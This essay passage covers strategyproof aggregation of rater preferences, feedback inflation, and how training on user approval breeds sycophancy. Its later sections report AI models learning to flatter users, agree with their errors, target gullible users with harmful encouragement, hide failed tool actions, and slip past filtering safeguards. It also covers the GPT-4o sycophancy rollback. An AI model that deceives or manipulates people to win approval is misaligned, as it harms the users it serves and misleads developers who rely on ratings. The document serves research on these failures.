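Something similar could happen in the office. Suppose a small legal team wants clause numbers in contract summaries but otherwise likes the same plain style as everyone else. If the assistant guesses from past requests who is a lawyer, the lawyers may start asking for clause numbers even in messages about lunch, so that it recognizes them. Developers looking at the logs would conclude that lawyers want clause numbers everywhere.

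Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- The service can assume that the minority is larger than it appears in the data. This helps minority users, but the service will misclassify more of the others.
- It can promise to ignore mainstream content when it classifies people. Minority users can then enjoy that content freely, though the service has less evidence to go on later.
- It can change what it shows new users at the start, choosing content that people are likely to enjoy and that also separates the groups well.

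They also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, about 60 percent of whom said they did things to shape their feeds. One reported watching videos from the right category to the end even when they weren't interesting. The survey supports the assumption that people think ahead, but it didn't test whether minorities distort their behavior more than majorities do.

A simpler remedy, often available to the office, is to let each person set the length and style of their own summaries. Then there is nothing to average, and nobody has to hint at who they are. Each person is back in the single-user assistance game, where a false report harms only the person who makes it. But developers can't offer a setting for everything, and they still train the underlying model on many people's judgements.

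### Training methods for strategic raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one rater can manipulate a method that estimates each rater's preferences and maximises the total. To put its example in terms of an assistant, suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about a friendly tone. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. By lying about friendliness, which they don't care about, the first rater gets an answer worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5.

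In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method, in its own worst case, gives people only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, but share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. The second choice would bring a total of nearly 10, but by Gibbard's theorem a strategyproof method mostly has to follow one person or stick to two options, and following one person brings a total of about 1.

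#### Taking the median of many preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as detail and friendliness, and that the assistant can vary each feature independently. Their algorithm estimates each rater's weights separately, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. It then takes the median weight for each feature and, allowing for the uncertainty, chooses the behavior with the highest worst-case benefit.

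The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so quadrupling n halves this limit. This holds only if each rater's comparisons cover everything the assistant might do, including behavior that no honest rater would want. The algorithm's shortfall from the best possible result has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows, but the other grows with k/√n. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

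The guarantee also assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many raters, which is false when strong preferences are all on one side. Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly dislike a feature (−1) and 40 percent badly need it (+9). The average is +3, so the assistant should include the feature, but the median is −1 however many raters there are. The algorithm has the same weakness as the median in the three-colleague example.

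#### Voting on each question

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) settle each choice between two answers by a vote, or by following a rater picked at random. These rules are strategyproof because they use only which answer a person prefers, so nobody gains by claiming a stronger preference. The rules can avoid Gibbard's limits partly because people's preferences in the model follow a weighted sum of features.

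People with strong but uncommon needs can lose a lot under these rules. Suppose 5 of 100 colleagues use screen readers and would each save 100 minutes a year if an assistant added written descriptions to charts, while the other 95 would each lose 1 minute a year scrolling past them. Always including the descriptions would save the group 405 minutes a year. Under a majority vote, the assistant would never include them. If it followed a random rater, it would include them 5 percent of the time and save about 20 minutes a year on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible benefit.

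They also prove that, in their model, ordinary pooled training has the same average effect on each person as following a randomly chosen rater on each question. Pooled training is therefore strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer, even when they prefer it only slightly. But real raters with mild preferences may choose their favourite only 60 percent of the time, and they could gain influence by choosing it every time.

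By contrast, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled training can resemble a Borda count, and that raters can then gain by lying. A Borda count scores each answer by how often it beats the others. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C, honest comparisons give A and B three wins each. If the first rater falsely says that C is better than B, B has only two wins and A wins overall.

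The two results differ because the assistant uses the scores differently. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the assistant sometimes has to choose between B and C, and the lie makes it choose C more often, which hurts the liar. If developers instead push the assistant towards the top-scoring answer, C never appears and the lie has no drawback. Raters have more reason to misreport the harder developers push the assistant towards high scores.

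Wojtowicz et al. applied their rules to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The extreme harm to minorities didn't arise in these data, and following random raters lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. But among 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers, some were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The developers could limit how much anyone may lose, although this lowers the average benefit. Such a limit would protect the colleagues with screen readers, but it also gives everyone a reason to overstate how much they would lose.

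#### Paying raters or charging them

Charging raters can let a system account for how strongly they feel without rewarding exaggeration. In the classic scheme, the VCG mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report imposes on others. Suppose one rater says that a detailed style is worth $5 to them, and two others say that a brief style is worth $2 each. The detailed style wins by 5 to 4, and the first rater pays the $4 that the others lose. If the detailed style were worth only $3 to the first rater, claiming $5 would still win, but they would pay $4 and end up $1 worse off.

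According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sun and colleagues developed in 2024 a scheme of this type for training language models. The survey also describes older methods that use payments to get truthful answers to subjective questions when there is no correct answer to check against.

Charging people according to the effect of their reports assumes that they all weigh money against the model's behavior in much the same way. It also favors people with more money, as a fee for urgent requests does. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Hao and Duan add that most of the schemes cover a single round of ratings, while raters who take part every week have more opportunities to manipulate.

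#### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan's own method needs no payments. Raters state how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system later learns which really was better. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α sets how quickly weights change. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the first answer is better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1 to sound more certain raises it to 0.30, so a rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible reports honestly.

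The method depends on raters wanting influence for its own sake. A rater who cares about how the model behaves could gain weight by being accurate on unimportant questions, then use it to back a false report on something that matters to them. Raters' motives also matter for the median. If each rater wants the system to pick their own number, Hao and Duan show that they will all converge on one number, which may not be what any of them believes.

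Learning which answer was better is also difficult when people's tastes differ. The 2024 paper treats customers' later experience as the truth, so in a company where most customers like short answers, a rater who honestly prefers long ones would keep losing influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) concentrates on checkable facts, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can later confirm. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best false report differs from their honest one by at most ε.

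Over time, the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater, but the guarantee is weak at first. With five raters and 100 rounds, the system's average squared error could still be about 0.27 higher than the best rater's, while always answering "50 percent" would give a squared error of only 0.25. The method did better in simulations, where the most accurate of five workers had more than 90 percent of the total weight after 500 rounds.

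#### What the methods assume and how researchers tested them

| Method | Assumption about raters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median of preferences | they care how the model behaves, and known features capture what they want | proofs only |
| Vote on each question | they care how the model behaves, and known features capture what they want | proofs, and real people's choices in data not designed to test lying |
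| Payments | they weigh money against the model's behavior | no tests on people in Hao and Duan's review of the schemes |
| Weights based on accuracy | they want influence, and the truth comes out later | proofs, simulated raters and data from radio sensors |

A company could find out fairly cheaply whether its raters respond to the rule. It could randomly split them into two groups and truthfully tell one group that the developers will use the average of its ratings, and the other that they will use the median. If raters exaggerate to move the average, ratings should be more spread out in the first group. The company would have to explain both rules clearly, because raters who don't understand the median may exaggerate out of habit.

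## Reading ratings that have drifted upward

Even raters who aren't trying to steer a model may become more generous over time. Suppose the share of the office assistant's ratings that are thumbs-up rose from 80 percent in January to 90 percent in June. The assistant may have improved, or the rise may be feedback inflation, which is an increase in ratings or expressed approval that does not come from better quality.

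| Cause of the rise | What has changed | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Better service | the answers | independent checks improve too |
| Politeness | what people are willing to say | private answers stay critical |
| Fear of harming someone | what a bad rating does to that person | ratings rise once they affect someone's pay |
| Different raters | who bothers to rate | people who rated in both months haven't changed |
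| Deliberate overstatement | what a high rating brings the rater | ratings fall when they stop bringing anything |

A change in who leaves ratings can greatly change the approval rate. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant and 800 are satisfied. If 2 percent of the satisfied users and 8 percent of the others leave a rating, the assistant gets 16 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so approval is 50 percent. If the dissatisfied users then tire of complaining and only 2 percent of them rate, the thumbs-down fall to 4 and approval rises to 80 percent, even though the same 800 people are satisfied.

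If inflation raised all ratings equally, developers could subtract it, as they can with equal exaggeration, but they would first have to measure it.

### How researchers separated inflation from better work

The best evidence comes from an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) found that employers' average rating of freelancers there rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect scores rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for short-term home rentals.

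Freelancers may have got better, so the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that was under less pressure to rise. They trained a model to predict the star rating from the employer's written comment, using 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter, and applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars over the period they compared, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 stars from the comments at the end of that period. Happier employers therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and lower standards account for the other 68 percent or so. When the researchers trained the model on a larger set of later comments, the share due to lower standards was 57 percent.

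This method assumes that words keep their meaning. The method understates inflation if "great" now means what "good" used to, and overstates it if employers have become blunter in writing. In a simpler check that gave a similar answer, the researchers compared 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015. The later ones came with ratings 0.11 stars higher, about half of the overall rise between those years. In the 2020 version of *Reputation Inflation*, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

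From April 2013, the marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or other employers. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who privately said "definitely not", 28.4 percent publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone answered favorably in private and gave a low rating in public. In June 2014 the private question changed to a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose, so better work is unlikely to explain the rise in public scores.

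### What happened when private scores became public

In March 2015 the marketplace began showing each freelancer's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. Scores then rose, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. In the estimate that Filippas and colleagues prefer, scores rose immediately by 0.07 points relative to what the comments predicted, and by another 0.011 points each month. At that monthly rate, the average would take about seven years to rise from 9.1 to 10.

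Freelancers could no longer easily take revenge on a particular employer, so the researchers concluded that employers mainly wanted to avoid damaging a freelancer's prospects. They also cite an Airbnb experiment in which hiding each side's review until both had written one reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. But the marketplace's change did not remove all pressure, because a freelancer could still ask for a good score before the job ended. In a survey, 20 percent of employers said they had felt pressure to make their public feedback more positive. In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Filippas and colleagues refer only to "likely causes".

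According to the researchers, ratings rise because once most freelancers have five stars, four stars marks someone as poor, so a kind employer has to give five. Kindness alone would explain high ratings but not rising ones. Their 2019 mathematical model doesn't capture this change in what four stars means, because it has only good and bad scores, with no middle score that can turn from good to bad. In that model, a bad score does a freelancer less harm as more employers lie, because a good score comes to mean less.

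Filippas and colleagues report that ratings of films and products inflate less, as we would expect if concern for the person being rated is the main cause. A chatbot doesn't lose wages when it gets a thumbs-down either, but staff may still rate an office AI assistant generously if they know the colleagues who built it.

### Who rates chatbots, and how well

Very few people rate a chatbot's answers unless it asks them to. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who regularly used an internal coding assistant. In nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6 percent), in 2 percent of conversations. Asking at the end of a conversation brings in many more ratings. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30,000 conversations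 with an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs. Users rated 16.7 percent of them, and the ratings clustered around 1 and 5 stars.

Much less is known about who these people are. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Over three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. But the researchers sought out people who had given feedback, partly through forums for AI enthusiasts, so the survey can't show what share of users rate or how raters differ from other users. None of these studies compares people who rate a public chatbot with those who don't.

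People with strong feelings are probably more likely to rate. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite their earlier account of a system whose feedback implied that 34 percent of answers were satisfactory. Their corrected estimate was 83 percent. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

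On Anthropic's Claude.ai, by contrast, most ratings are positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Anthropic released stronger models during that year, but the share of rated conversations about software development also fell. The paper is about how conversations might distort users' beliefs and decisions, and it does not try to separate the causes of the rise. Without a second measure of satisfaction like the one from the marketplace, nobody can tell how much of the eight-point rise is inflation.

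Ratings also agree poorly with outside judgements. Ferreira and colleagues had three people read 100 of the Alexa conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. When the scores were reduced to positive or negative, the readers agreed with one another 80 percent of the time but with the user only 61 percent of the time, and chance would produce about 50 percent. The readers were only about 0.3 stars stricter than the users, with an average of 2.7 stars compared with 3.0. The sample had 20 conversations at each star level, which is why the users' average was 3.0. The paper reports a larger gap because it compares the readers' average with 3.4, the users' average for all rated conversations.

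The disagreement doesn't prove that users rate badly, because the readers didn't have to cook the meal. Users who finished a task gave 4.17 stars on average, while those who never started one gave 3.05, so their ratings did reflect how the task went. In another comparison, *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were much more lenient in their scores than in their written answers to an interviewer. But a language model scored those written answers, so some of the gap may come from the model scoring them too low.

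### What is lost when nearly everyone approves

The starling researchers' measure of uncertainty also gives the maximum information a rating can carry. If half of all ratings are thumbs-up, that maximum is 1 bit. At 80 percent it is about 0.72 bits, and at 98 percent it is about 0.14. Developers then need about seven ratings to learn as much as they could from one at 50 percent. Roughly four fifths of the remaining information comes from the 2 percent that are thumbs-down, so a few accidental clicks can ruin it.

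A finer scale doesn't help much if most people use only the top of it. The freelance marketplace's public scores had 17 possible values, but from 2014 to 2016 about 83 percent were at or near the maximum. By the same formula, a public score carried at most about 1.2 bits of information, while an answer to the private question about rehiring, which had only four options, carried up to 1.4.

### Repairing the ratings

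Suppose two colleagues, Maya and Tom, rate the same four answers. An expert has ranked the answers from P (best) to S (worst).

| Answer | Maya's stars | Tom's stars | Maya, relative to her average | Tom, relative to his average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| R | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| S | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The developers then test two new versions of the assistant. Maya gives 4 stars to an answer from the first version, and Tom gives 3 stars to an answer from the second. The second version probably did better despite its lower raw score, because 4 is half a star below Maya's average and 3 is half a star above Tom's.

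**Comparing each user with their own average** corrects for different rating habits, but it can't recover a preference the user never expressed. Maya gave P and Q the same score, so no calculation will reveal which she preferred. Most users also rate too seldom to have a meaningful average. The Google developers, for example, left about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. The method also hides real progress. If Tom gives the next four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars, his average rises to 3.5 but his scores relative to it stay the same as before, whether the assistant has improved or he has become more generous.

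The developers could settle that question with **items of known quality**, for example by slipping answer R in among the new ones. If Tom still gives it 2 stars, the new answers are probably better, but if he now gives it 3, his standards have dropped by a star. The developers would need many such items, because people don't rate perfectly consistently. Tom may also recognize R, and the developers can't give known bad answers to people who are relying on the assistant for real work. His standards might even rise as he gets used to better answers, in which case his ratings could stay steady while the answers improved.

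The wording of labels can also anchor a scale. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes a randomized trial in an online labor market in which labels such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflation. In Garg and Johari's *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), new rating questions in such a market showed no visible inflation overall during the test, but among clients who gave at least ten ratings, scores could rise by a full point after 100 ratings. New labels would probably lose their effect sooner in an office, where the staff are the same every day, than in a marketplace with a steady supply of newcomers.

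**A choice between two answers** would show whether Maya prefers P or Q, however generously she rates. ChatGPT's interface has included a version of this, in which users who asked for a new answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. But these users were often unhappy with the first answer, so they aren't typical. A choice also can't show that both answers are bad, and users have to read twice as much. To track quality over time, the developers could always pair a new answer with one saved from January. If new answers win 60 percent of these comparisons in February and 75 percent in June, the assistant has probably improved.

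**Private ratings** help if people are afraid of hurting someone. The office could hide individual ratings from the team that built the assistant. But the marketplace's experience suggests that people stay candid only while their ratings have little effect on anyone, and such ratings are not much use to the developers.

**Correcting for who rates** means estimating approval separately for each topic, then weighting the topics by how often people ask about them. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on simulated feedback, where the plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough estimates of how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Without those estimates, the errors were 22 to 33 points. They argue that a company can estimate these figures from its own feedback. That seems optimistic,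 because equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down can result from poor answers, or from good answers with a few critics who are much more likely to rate.

**Measuring outcomes later** avoids relying on opinions. The office could check whether anyone had to correct the assistant's figures. *Working with AI* (2025) used a language model to judge whether an assistant had completed each task, because people doing some kinds of task may rate more harshly than people doing others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) chose heart reactions as its signal partly because they correlate with longer-term measures, such as whether users come back.

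Such links can be weak. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between how positive developers' messages were in one four-week period and whether they used the assistant in the next. People also keep using a tool because their employer offers no other. Some outcomes appear too late to be useful, since a mistake that a model makes in a contract may go unnoticed until the model's developers have replaced it with a new one.

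## Assistants that learn to please the people who rate them

When people rate an assistant's answers, the assistant becomes the sender and approval takes the place of food. Flattery is a very easy way to win approval. The office assistant needs no more computing to tell a colleague that her plan is excellent than to tell her that the budget doesn't add up.

The comparison with begging holds fairly well up to this point. Users often can't tell whether an answer is accurate, just as parents can't see how hungry their young are, so both respond to signals that only partly track what they care about. Training also reinforces whatever brought approval, much as hand-raised sparrows learned to beg in the way that got them fed. An assistant loses nothing by flattering someone who can't check its answer, so the exchange itself does little to keep it honest.

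The comparison with a chick fails because approval affects an assistant only through the training that developers choose. A parent bird can't change what food does for a chick, but developers can decide how much a thumbs-up counts, deduct points for agreeing with an error, or ignore ratings on some topics. A single assistant also deals with millions of people, so it can learn to flatter some and not others.

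### How a small bias grows

Suppose that 10 percent of the office assistant's answers are flattering and the rest are accurate. Users approve of 80 percent of the flattering answers and 70 percent of the accurate ones. In each round of training, the developers make each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its approval. After one round, the two kinds stand at 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 to 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63, so flattery has risen to 11.3 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 8/7, which gives

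odds after n rounds = (1/9) × (8/7)ⁿ.

| Rounds | Flattering answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 18% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 73.0% |
| 17 | 52% | 75.2% |
| 30 | 86% | 78.6% |

The approval rates in this illustration are invented, and real training doesn't run in such neat rounds. Overall approval rises throughout, so developers who watched only that figure would think the assistant was improving. With a gap of one point instead of ten (71 percent against 70), flattery would take 155 rounds to make up more than half of answers. If accurate answers had the ten-point advantage, the same procedure would cut flattery to about 1 percent in 17 rounds.

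Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case. In the idealised form of preference training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's score from the reward model and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. If r is the logarithm of the approval rate, the 17 rounds above are the same as a single step with β = 17. For any given request, training increases agreement with a user's error exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average for answers that agree than for answers that correct. When β is small, this just means comparing average scores. When it is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can decide the outcome, even if correcting answers score better on average.

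Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour errors, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with errors rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. Optimising harder for approval can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic or more truthful, depending on the question.

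### What raters prefer

Evidence that people reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels.

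Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. The effects were small, and no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers selected answers using the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

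Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries. Many of the larger gaps occurred where the user's claim was valid.

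For false claims about moral or personal matters, though, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The raters, questions and instructions all differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Still, a developer can't assume that a preference for flattery in one group of raters will appear in another.

A better-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show that training makes models better at fooling people. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. After training, the share of output that people approved was 6 to 14 percentage points higher, depending on the task and the reward model, but the share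 that was correct barely changed.

That evidence now looks weak. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and traced much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

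### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Carroll had earlier helped run the most detailed experiment on that incentive, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
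| Therapy talk | a user wants to go on with something harmful, such as gambling or theft | to encourage it |
| Booking | a booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | to claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | a user's question reveals their opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

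In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the assistant held a new batch of conversations. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process with the new version. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two answers to the same request. The assistant had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with another family of models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

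It seems unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement to gamble. In the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The assistant saw background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

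So few users can matter partly because of how the examples are selected. The best-rated sixteenth is 6.25 percent of all conversations, so if every conversation with the gameable 2 percent of users ended up there, those conversations would make up almost a third of the good examples. As long as the assistant can tell users apart, it also gains approval from the gameable ones without losing any from the rest.

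The assistant could also learn from cues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to tell them apart by color, and did so faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. When neither the notes nor the opening messages gave a clue, it worked out whom to encourage during the conversation, but less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

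### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests, which could have misled anyone relying on them.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a fourth version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as whether the user really wanted to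 visit New York in that weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding such an error was deception.

In therapy talk and political questions, filtering caught most of the blatant cases, but the assistant could still become clearly harmful by learning from borderline conversations the filter let through.

General tests often missed the problem too, since a test without gullible users can't reveal flattery aimed at them. Scores on two sycophancy tests from the 2023 paper and on a test for toxic language changed little after training, and not at all when 2 percent of users were gameable.

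All the users in this experiment were simulated. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the risky action always enjoyed it, which raised their later ratings. The results therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can produce, but not how often it happens in products. The researchers had cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but that evidence is now doubtful.

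### What happened in real products

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained an assistant on real users' reactions. People could add a heart to a chatbot reply, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The developers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

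| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. So the assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Most of the other changes were in tone, which became more cheerful. The paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent drop.

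OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within three days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

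OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test that could block a release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. The trial and the training both counted thumbs-up ratings, so the trial couldn't reveal that those ratings were the problem.

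This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and listed several changes that may have contributed, including fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs-up data.

### How sycophantic newer models are

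Models now differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the newest ones available by the end of 2026. The least sycophantic model agreed inappropriately with 0.18 percent of the messages, and the most sycophantic with 47.88 percent. Ordinary users send fewer messages of this kind, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

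Inappropriate agreement rose in every model when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The average increase was 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text wasn't the cause. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

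Most of this behavior may start before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The first stage teaches a model to predict text, the second has it imitate example answers, and the third trains it on preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after the second stage were at least 92 percent of their scores after the third. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after the second stage came when OLMo 3's developers, having finished preference training, rewarded the model for answers that a computer could check. Its score on a test of agreement with opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent.

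Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace two sycophantic habits to different stages of training. They put a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards the suggestion, and they shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user objected after the model had answered, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," these models mostly kept their answers, but every later version changed its answer more often than the early model it came from.

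The two papers report different results for early models under pressure. In Yang's test, such models abandoned 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers. But Yang's team used a series of objections that escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao's used a single objection with no reason given.

Both papers are evidence against raters' vanity alone explaining sycophancy. But the models they tested learned from curated sets of preferences, while GPT-4o's update used people's ratings of answers to their own questions. Models may also learn to please raters when they are trained to imitate example answers. OpenAI says some of its examples come from existing models, and new models may copy the habit if those models had already learned it.

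### What user feedback gets right

An assistant that didn't learn from user feedback would have faults that went unnoticed. Even while explaining the withdrawal, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who asked for a table and got three paragraphs knows that the response was wrong, but a paid rater reviewing other people's requests may not know why the table mattered.

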